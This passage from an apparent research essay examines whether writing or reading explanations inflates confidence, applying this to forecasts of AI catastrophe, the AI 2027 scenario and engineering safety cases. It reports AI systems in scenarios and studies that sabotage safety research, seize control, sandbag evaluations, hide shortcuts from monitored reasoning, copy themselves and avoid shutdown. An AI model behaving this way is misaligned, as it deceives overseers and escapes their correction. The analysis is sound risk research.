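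There is, however, good evidence on the smaller question of whether an explanation makes people trust what an AI system has just told them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question, a language model's answer and the model's explanation of it. Participants then estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the main comparison, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest contained no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

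Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation than when it came with none, and more still when the explanation was long. The extra trust was not justified, because the long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 57% of the time without an explanation and 54% of the time with a long one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

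Unlike the others, this study used questions with known answers, so the researchers could check whether the added confidence was deserved. It was not, because the explanations made wrong answers more believable along with right ones. The models gave good-sounding explanations whether or not their answers were right, so an explanation should hardly have changed anyone's confidence.

This result may not generalize well, because the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. Many of the questions came from professional and university subjects, and when people overruled the model's choice on those, they were right only 33% of the time. Experts might have got more from the longer explanations. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are also old now. Newer models are right more often, so trusting them is more reasonable, but their explanations may not be any better at helping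 people spot wrong answers.

People paid attention to how sure the model sounded. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy, participants' confidence was much more accurate. An honest statement of uncertainty helped them more than another eighty words of reasons did.

Unlike the studies of catastrophe arguments, the experiment compares people who were given an explanation with people who were given only the claim. It doesn't show whether producing an explanation affects people differently from being given one. Longer explanations could raise confidence by suggesting that the source knows its subject, as Tešić and Hahn found for human speakers. A manager who asks a chatbot why a safeguard will hold will get several fluent paragraphs, and so will a student who asks how AI could escape human control. Both should discount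 what they read, because an explanation's length can itself raise confidence.

### When facts do the work

Research on conspiracy theories suggests that people are more selective about what persuades them than the results so far might imply. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a language model, which argued against it. In earlier work, such conversations had reduced belief by a surprising amount. The new experiments, with 2,193 people, removed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones were needed to reduce belief.

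Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The table gives the average fall in the first experiment.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The model aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 points |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants know the model will try to persuade them | 9.1 points |
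| The model uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without facts, the model relied much more on stories and metaphors, which persuaded people much less. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message written for each participant, with no conversation, still reduced belief by 11.8 points.

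The groups were too small to rule out moderate differences between the other versions, so a change that removed a third of the effect could have gone undetected. But the gap between the version without facts and the rest is large, which is evidence against the idea that any fluent text will persuade people. Shorter replies were also no less persuasive than long ones, whereas length alone raised confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

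One likely reason for the difference is that the model could answer the particular evidence each person had given. Someone who believes the moon landings were faked because of the way a flag moved, for example, can learn why it moved. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues got reasons they couldn't check, on questions they mostly knew nothing about. Arguments about AI catastrophe fall somewhere between the two. Readers can check facts about how present systems behave, but nobody can look up whether a future system will resist shutdown or whether ten safeguards will fail together. People have only explanations to go on for those steps, so explanations probably have more influence there.

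*Just the Facts* can therefore separate the combined effect of facts and reasoned arguments from the effect of everything else a persuader does. It didn't separate the effect of evidence that something is true from the effect of an explanation of how it could be true. The model in the last row wasn't allowed to use either evidence or explanation.

### Writing out one's own reasons

The same experiment happens to include a small test of whether explaining a belief raises confidence in it. In the standard version, people named their conspiracy theory and said why they found it convincing. On the next page they wrote more about what had led them to it, including any evidence or personal experience, and then rated their belief. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 137 people to give the rating before that second page. If writing out your reasons makes you more confident, the people who gave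 their rating after the second page should have rated their belief higher.

People who had already written the second page averaged 80.5, compared with 82.5 for people who hadn't yet written it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points lower to about 1 point higher for those who had written the page, so a large explanation effect is very unlikely here.

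This result is only weak evidence about other beliefs. Everyone had already given some reasons on the first page. Many had held their theories for a long time, and participants were already so sure that their ratings had little room to rise. The researchers also excluded anyone whose rating was below 50. If writing made some people doubt their theory enough to fall below 50, they would have been excluded while similar people in the other group remained, which would make writing look more favourable to belief than it was. Still, the result fits the earlier suggestion that one more explanation changes little once a person has made up their mind.

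Only one experiment on AI seems to have asked people to imagine themselves in a scenario before estimating probabilities. The pilot *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* had only 42 participants, all from an online group for readers of LessWrong. About half of them imagined being the president of the United States and having to decide whether to attack first when China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI system. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries, such as a robust joint pause in AI development or inspections of each other's laboratories.

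People who had considered the crisis gave higher estimates for all four, by between 5 and 9 percentage points. Although they had imagined a conflict, they were more hopeful about agreement. Perhaps they saw how badly a crisis could go and expected governments to see it too. If so, a frightening scenario can raise people's estimates of a reassuring outcome by giving them a reason to expect it. However, with about 20 people in each group, the combined result was only just significant (p = 0.04), and nobody gave an estimate for catastrophe itself.

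*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 language models given the same survey question. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. We can't infer from this what happens in people, and the models were reasoning about the whole question, whereas the explanation effect comes from working on one side of it.

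The experiment that is missing would be easy to design. Researchers could run the two-group test on AI catastrophe, giving everyone the same facts and adding a third group that only summarises them. The difficulty is the number of people. Estimates of this risk are widely scattered, and if their standard deviation is about 25 percentage points, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, each group needs about

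$$2 \times \left(\frac{2.8 \times 25}{5}\right)^2 = 392$$

people. If explaining moved people by only 1.3 points, the average rise in the AI Impacts poll, each group would need about 5,800. Asking for estimates both before and after would reduce these numbers a good deal, at the price of giving participants an earlier answer to stick to.

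## Documented cases: a catastrophe scenario and safety cases

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but people outside the laboratory do write long explanations of how AI could cause a catastrophe and of why particular systems are safe. Sometimes records also show what the writers believed before and afterwards, or what they missed. These cases can show, for example, that engineers can write a detailed argument for an aircraft's safety and overlook the fault that destroys it. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators mostly study failures. They also can't show that explaining made anyone more confident, because nobody knows what the same people would have believed without writing an explanation.

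### A scenario with two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, which they call their best guess. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, who ran the essay experiment on his blog, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

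Eli Lifland, another author, summarises the plot in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. By early 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI systems that can do nearly all of its programming, and China steals one of them. OpenBrain's systems speed up AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. They also acquire their own goals, and staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. An employee quits and leaks the evidence to a newspaper, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

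In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The systems design successors that share their goals, gradually come to run the economy, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, and this works.

### How likely did the authors think it was?

The team never expected events to follow the story exactly. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo calls the probability of "literally this scenario" "extremely small". Lifland gives the example of the AI systems' goal. The story needed a particular one, so the team picked the goal it thought most likely, and he recalls giving it a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. On larger matters, such as whether the systems would have unintended goals at all, the team tried to write what it thought would probably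 happen.

They were also less sure of the date than the title suggests. They considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of AI that outperforms human experts, but their median dates, by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Max Harms explains why this matters in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose a forecaster gives such AI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 24%, and the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

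Harms attributes the gap partly to the way the team wrote the story. They asked at each point what would most plausibly happen next, and people who plan projects like this usually underestimate how long they will take. Wars, new laws and criminal chief executives get in the way, and Harms thinks such surprises can slow AI down by more than they can speed it up. Lifland describes the same difficulty. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time. Yet if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in five years is

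$$1 - 0.97^{60} \approx 84\%.$$

Choosing the most plausible story for each month therefore produces a five-year scenario that is implausibly smooth. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises. Harms still takes the danger seriously. In the timeline he considers most likely, humanity loses control in 2028, and he thinks only the scenario's "race" ending is realistic.

Some readers still took the story as a firm prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, complains that several news outlets, including the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror*, implied that it had been confident about 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note to the scenario's website to correct this. The misreading is what we would expect if a detailed story makes its outcome seem more certain.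 But it could also come from the year in the story's title, or from the fact that a definite prediction makes a better headline than a probability distribution.

### What the authors believed before and after writing

If writing an explanation raises confidence, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts should have moved towards the story as they wrote it. AI Futures Project has published enough of their past forecasts to check this. The table gives their median dates for AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

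| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (work on the first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland, who wrote most of the first draft, moved his forecast seven years closer to the story's date before publication, while Kokotajlo moved his a year further away. Kokotajlo had given 2027 as his median since 2022, so his view may already have been too firm for another explanation to affect it.

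Lifland's shift has other possible causes, though. He mentions surprisingly good test results and early versions of the team's forecasting model. He also says that his view shifted in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected such AI sooner. Writing the scenario may have contributed, but all of this happened to one man in the same fifteen months, and the record offers no way to separate the causes.

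After publication, both men moved their dates later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They then began to move their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

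The largest change came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that the milestone in the table arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

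The authors moved their dates away from 2027 when progress disappointed them and back when it surprised them. People clinging to a story would not have changed their dates this often, or in both directions. This resembles the finding that explanations have little influence once people have real data.

Their way of checking the scenario, however, tests how fast events happen better than it tests which events happen. Kokotajlo describes the method in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and then makes his forecast faster or slower to match. If he is generous about what counts as "roughly on track", he will treat nearly every mismatch as an error about speed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did report other kinds of errors. The scenario predicted that China would bring its AI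 companies together in a national project by mid-2026, which had not happened. They say their biggest error concerned a survey of how important the public considers AI.

Kokotajlo also became somewhat more confident in August 2026 because three ways of forecasting automated programming gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had made the three forecasts, because the same authors chose the inputs for all of them and concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

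The scenario has nevertheless been more accurate about the speed of AI progress than many more cautious predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records on world politics had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Leaders of AI companies were the main group who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. So we can't assume that people with a gripping story must be overconfident or that people without one are well calibrated. But fast progress is only the first half of the scenario, and it is weak evidence about whether AI systems will acquire goals of their own and kill people to achieve them.

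### A vivid story with few rivals

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, calls AI 2027 an effective work of fiction in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He complains that its authors made one nightmare vivid without seriously analysing alternatives or saying how likely those were. He also thinks the story hides the steps that most need explaining. Each AI system is far better than the last, but readers learn little about how anyone built it. Instead, they read that the president has seen it in a briefing, which makes its existence feel established.

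The second criticism matters because a reader who can retell the whole plot may think they understand how superintelligence would come about, when they mostly understand how politicians would react to it.

The first criticism is partly fair. As Marcus acknowledges, the scenario has two endings, but they share everything up to the autumn of 2027. Neither describes a future in which AI progress stalls or the systems never develop goals of their own. A reader who works through both has explained two ways the crisis could end, but not how it could be avoided. Kokotajlo agrees that a larger set of scenarios would make people less prone to false certainty. His team held a contest for alternatives but received only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

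Marcus goes on to calculate the story's probability. He supposes that it needs eight unlikely things to happen and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. If the eight are independent,

$$0.05^8 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-11},$$

or about one in 26 billion. This calculation depends almost entirely on independence, which Marcus assumes for simplicity. An AI that does research better than any human would make most of the later steps much easier. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is about 0.04%, ten million times higher. The exact story is still very unlikely, as Kokotajlo agrees. They really disagree about how many similar stories could end the same way.

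Marcus also predicted that the scenario would prove too fast "by years if not decades". He doubted that AI agents would be much help with AI research by the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Anthropic makes that prediction look much weaker than it did in 2025.

### The model behind the date

The scenario's website includes forecasting models with graphs and computer code. Sun mentions the blogger titotal, a physicist by training, who argued that errors in the model of AI timelines gave readers an illusion of certainty.

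One version of that model starts with the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 this was about 15 minutes. The model assumes that it doubles in 4.5 months, and that each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *infinitely many* doublings is then

$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

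So the curve reaches infinity in under four years, wherever it starts. Even if AI in 2025 could only do tasks lasting a few billionths of a second, the curve would have reached infinity on the same date. The forecasters gave this version about a 40% chance.

titotal then fitted a different curve, with the same number of adjustable quantities, to the same data. It fitted about equally well, but for 2030 it gave tasks lasting a few months instead of infinitely long ones. In all, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible argument behind it, and their dates for superhuman programming ranged from within a year to never. This is a form of counterexplanation. A reader who sees one smooth curve through a few points can easily think that the data chose it, until someone draws another.

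Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500 for them, but maintained that superhuman programming by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. Lifland says the timelines model mainly explained reasoning the team already had, and that changing the date in the story would have taken a lot of rewriting. If the date had come from the model, finding serious faults in the model should have removed most of the support for the date. But a belief with other support can reasonably survive the loss of one argument, as Anderson and colleagues pointed out. Readers who trusted the date because of the graphs had weaker grounds, because the date hadn't come from the graphs.

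### Does writing a scenario test it?

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defends detailed scenarios on the grounds that writing out the details is a good way to *find* mistakes. For example, someone might propose that the United States should win a race to advanced AI without saying what happens next. If they have to write that part too, they must decide what the country does with its lead before China catches up, and they may discover that they don't know.

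Kokotajlo describes one of his team's war games, in which players asked their AI systems to build reliable lie detectors. Negotiators could then check whether the other side meant to keep a treaty, and the president could test officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before that game.

These are real discoveries, and they show that writing produces ideas, but they don't show that it makes people's probabilities more accurate. The group warns that writers can become more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over, and that describing a future in painstaking detail makes it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

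Whether writing tests a belief or entrenches it depends on what the writers do when they find a problem in the story. While working on a later scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying. They added a crash programme to develop the technology for checking. This was the right response for a policy proposal, because it filled a gap in the plan.

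For a forecast, the same repair has a cost that is easy to overlook. Suppose a pause has a 40% chance of lasting if the countries can check on each other and a 5% chance if they can't, and that they have a 20% chance of developing the technology in time. The chance of a lasting pause is

$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 12\%.$$

A writer who adds the crash programme and then judges how plausible the pause is will be thinking of the 40%. This addition makes the story read better without making the outcome more likely.

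The team did treat one important failure as evidence. For a while they tried to write a happy ending in which humanity gets enough time to make AI safe even if the problem is hard, but Lifland says nothing they came up with seemed realistic. They concluded that such an outcome would need very favourable politics. The exercise ought to work this way, because people with coherent beliefs can gain confidence from a successful explanation only if a failed one would have lowered their confidence.

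Still, the people who failed to write that ending already thought a catastrophe fairly likely, and explaining an alternative does little for people who find it far-fetched, as with the baseball followers who explained a Marlins win. A better test would ask both worried writers and people who expect AI to go well to write both endings, then have outsiders judge how plausible each ending is without knowing which group wrote it.

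### An aircraft everyone thought was safe

Engineers have been writing reassuring explanations for much longer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people, and its armed forces also use them.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for many years. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

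Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best chance to prevent the accident but had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its part as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and a further 30% unclassified.

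This differs from the explanation effect because the engineers were confident before they wrote the argument, and writing it failed to test their confidence. Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts, reorganisation and poor leadership, so biased reasoning was at most part of the cause. His recommendations included renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would at least change the hypothesis that their writers set out to explain.

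Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for and favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

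The experiments on explanation make this plausible, but accidents can't establish it. An inquiry after a crash finds the flawed safety case, but nobody investigates when a safety case prevents a crash, for example by prompting someone to replace a leaking pipe. To learn whether the format does more harm than good, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without safety cases, or randomly assign engineers to argue for or against the safety of a design with known faults.

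### Writing the doubts into the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept that safety cases are vulnerable to confirmation bias, but they would reform the format rather than abandon it. Under their approach, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers, the people writing a safety case must record reasons for doubting it, called defeaters. They must then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to address it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They may stop looking for doubts only when they have searched so thoroughly that no credible new one would change the decision.

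They also want authors to ask how strongly each piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. One measure they discuss is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim is false})}.$$

Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that a filter blocks dangerous requests, and a team of testers attacks it for a week without getting through. If the filter is sound, there is a 95% chance of that result. Mediocre testers might also fail 60% of the time against a flawed filter, in which case the engineer's confidence should rise only to about 86%. If the testers are good enough to miss a flaw just 10% of the time, it should rise to about 97%. The sentence "experts attacked the filter for a week and failed" would look equally reassuring in a safety case either way. An author who must estimate how often the testers would miss a flaw has to imagine the filter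 being flawed, which a one-sided argument leaves out.

This can still fail if authors choose doubts they already know how to answer. Someone sure that a system is safe will tend to think of weak objections, and refuting twenty of them may make that person more confident. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also want independent assessors to challenge the argument.

### Safety cases for AI

AI developers and government institutes have adapted the format for AI models. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's safety policy has called for the company to review a safety case before releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published safety case templates and sketches for others to build on.

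The simplest kind of safety case argues that a model can't cause some harm because it lacks the ability. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) gave Google DeepMind's models and others five tests of whether they could get around human oversight and eleven of how well they understood their own situation. The models did poorly enough that the researchers concluded these models almost certainly couldn't do serious harm by secretly working against their developers. An assessor looking for defeaters would ask whether a model failed because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The argument also doesn't carry over to more capable models.

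Arguments that a *capable* model is safe are less developed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a "how possibly" explanation of safety, like the one *AI 2027* gives of catastrophe. It describes how developers might one day argue that an AI research assistant is honest because they trained it by having AI systems debate each other. The argument works only if good debating implies honesty and the system stays honest once it is in use. The researchers list the open problems that would have to be solved before either step could be relied on.

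In 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. It published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Anthropic brought in METR as an outside critic of the first report, and METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. That position is sensible if other evidence supports the conclusion. But someone showing belief perseverance would also keep the conclusion after rejecting some of the reasons for it, so a reviewer in this position should say what their remaining confidence is based on.

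In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google gives an example of how easily a reassuring explanation can fit the evidence. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, as it would have if it had been taking fewer of them. But the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention had more than tripled, which nobody could have learned just from how often it discussed them.

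## Estimating the effect's share in beliefs about AI

We have to use a figure from experiments on other topics to estimate how much explaining adds to people's fears about AI, or to their confidence in its safety. Percentage points are a poor unit for that figure. A rise of ten points is modest for someone who starts at 50%, but it triples the estimate of someone who starts at 5% and is impossible for someone who starts at 95%.

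Odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 (0.5/0.5) to 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The same 1.5-fold increase in odds raises an estimate of 5% to about 7.3%. A given piece of evidence also multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever a person's starting estimate, so we can use odds to compare the effect of explaining with the effect of learning a fact.

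Adding is easier than multiplying, so it helps to take the natural logarithm:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, going from 50% to 60% and going from 5% to 7.3% are both rises of 0.41.

### The size of one explanation

For explanations that people write themselves, the most useful figure comes from Hirt and Markman's study of baseball followers. Explaining why the Expos might win raised the followers' estimates of that outcome by 0.96 in log-odds. For explanations that people read, Tešić and Hahn's largest experiment found a log-odds increase of 0.46 when the speakers were non-experts and 0.24 when they were experts.

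The table compares these figures with two measured changes in beliefs about AI, and shows what each would do to an estimate of 5%.

| What people did | Change in the average | Change in log-odds | An estimate of 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote an explanation (baseball) | 46% to 69% | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Read a non-expert's explanation | 49.0% to 60.3% | 0.46 | 7.7% |
| Read an expert's explanation | 64.8% to 70.0% | 0.24 | 6.3% |
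| Attended the Harvard event on AI | 50.5% to 56.9% | 0.26 | 6.4% |
| Read one short argument in the AI Impacts poll | about 24% to 25.3% | 0.07 | 5.3% |

The rise that Kestin and Soares measured at Harvard is about as large as the effect of reading an expert's explanation, so the explanation effect could account for all of it. But the audience also heard facts, which may have caused some of the rise.

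The poll suggests that the borrowed figures may be too large for AI. If its short arguments had had the same effect as the experts' explanations, the average should have risen to nearly 29%. Perhaps many participants had already heard the arguments, or a few lines about human extinction are less convincing than a few about the Black Death.

AI experts' views also seem hard to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 experts, each person read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was a *Wired* article that didn't mention catastrophe. People's views barely changed, whichever passage they read. But only 87 people reached the questions that followed, about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed an effect of the size shown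 in the table.

These figures are rough because the baseball groups had about 19 people each and the calculation treats a group's average as one person's estimate. An AI catastrophe may also be harder to explain than a baseball team's win, and people who struggle to explain something can end up thinking it less likely.

### The gap between the camps

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an attempt by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues to find out why informed people disagree so widely about AI. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned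 participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other camp, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Gap in log-odds |
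|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 0.10% | 25% | 5.8 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% | 5.3 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 3.8 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.4 |

Eight weeks of work narrowed the main gap by about 0.5, roughly the effect of reading one explanation. Some of that narrowing came from events outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

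The remaining gap of 5.3 is about 13 times the shift from 50% to 60%, and between five and six times the shift among the baseball followers. If the two camps had started with the same belief and each had then written one explanation for its own side, their shifts in opposite directions would add up to 1.9, or 36% of the gap. If each camp had only read an explanation from a non-expert, the shifts would add up to 17% of the gap.

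However, Rosenberg and colleagues picked people *because* they disagreed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament that gives a less extreme comparison. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. That gap is 2.1 in log-odds, so one written explanation on each side would be enough to produce 92% of it. The effect's estimated share therefore depends heavily on whose disagreement we are trying to explain.

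The tournament participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much.

This lack of movement is evidence against a large explanation effect. In the 2023 project, people had to summarise the other camp's case in their own words, which is a little like counterexplanation, and by the end both camps could do it well. If one-sided explaining had produced most of the camps' disagreement about AI, weeks of summarising the other side should have reduced it more. This isn't decisive, because summarising an argument is different from working out why it might be true, and counterexplanation does little for people who find the other outcome far-fetched.

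### What kept them apart

Both camps thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned participants' was 2045. The camps also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

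The concerned and sceptical participants agreed more closely about the next 1,000 years, but this is hard to interpret, partly because that question also covered milder outcomes, such as a large fall in human well-being. The explanation effect raises confidence in the particular outcome that someone explains, and the concerned participants had probably thought most about AI taking over this century. The effect may therefore have widened the gap on that outcome without making them gloomier about AI in general. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, their median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%. For people misusing AI in a way that badly damages human well-being, the sceptics gave the higher median, 4% against 2%. A simple disagreement about how fast AI will become dangerous could produce much the same pattern.

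One sceptic came close to describing the explanation effect, writing that the concerned participants' forecasts were inflated because they found catastrophic futures far easier to imagine than benign ones. A concerned participant summarised another common complaint, that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". The sceptics also had an explanation of their own, that many things would all have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. A concerned participant thought instead that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

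The two camps may also have turned their uncertainty into probabilities differently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one. If they ask whether a star *could* come up, 4/6 is reasonable. CSET recommends methods that keep these two figures apart. A mechanism for AI catastrophe mostly shows that catastrophe could happen, just as a side of the die might have a star. Someone who raises their estimate for that reason and someone who waits for direct evidence can give very different probabilities even if they know the same facts.

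The sceptics were waiting for evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what they would believe if, by 2030, METR or a similar organisation found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic would then put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1% instead of 0.1%, a shift of 2.3 in log-odds. This is more than twice the effect of writing an explanation in the baseball experiment.

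Trust in safety researchers also mattered. For the concerned camp, one of the most informative events would be several leading safety researchers halving their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it wouldn't change their estimates at all.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments seems to explain only a small part of scepticism about AI catastrophe. The 2025 survey of AI experts suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments, since only 21% of its participants said they knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself and gain power. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was just −0.23. Even if this correlation arose entirely because familiarity changes the belief, familiarity would account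 for only about 5% of the variation in it (0.23 squared). The sceptics in the 2023 project also learned the arguments well enough to summarise them and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

The survey's other main finding, that experts' beliefs formed two clusters, may be more useful. Experts who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Others expected AI to act more like an agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself. These views probably affect which explanations come easily. Somebody who thinks of AI as a tool can readily explain why it will stay under control, but would struggle to explain how it might resist. Giving the easier explanation could then strengthen their original view, though the survey didn't test this.

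### How much assumptions about progress matter

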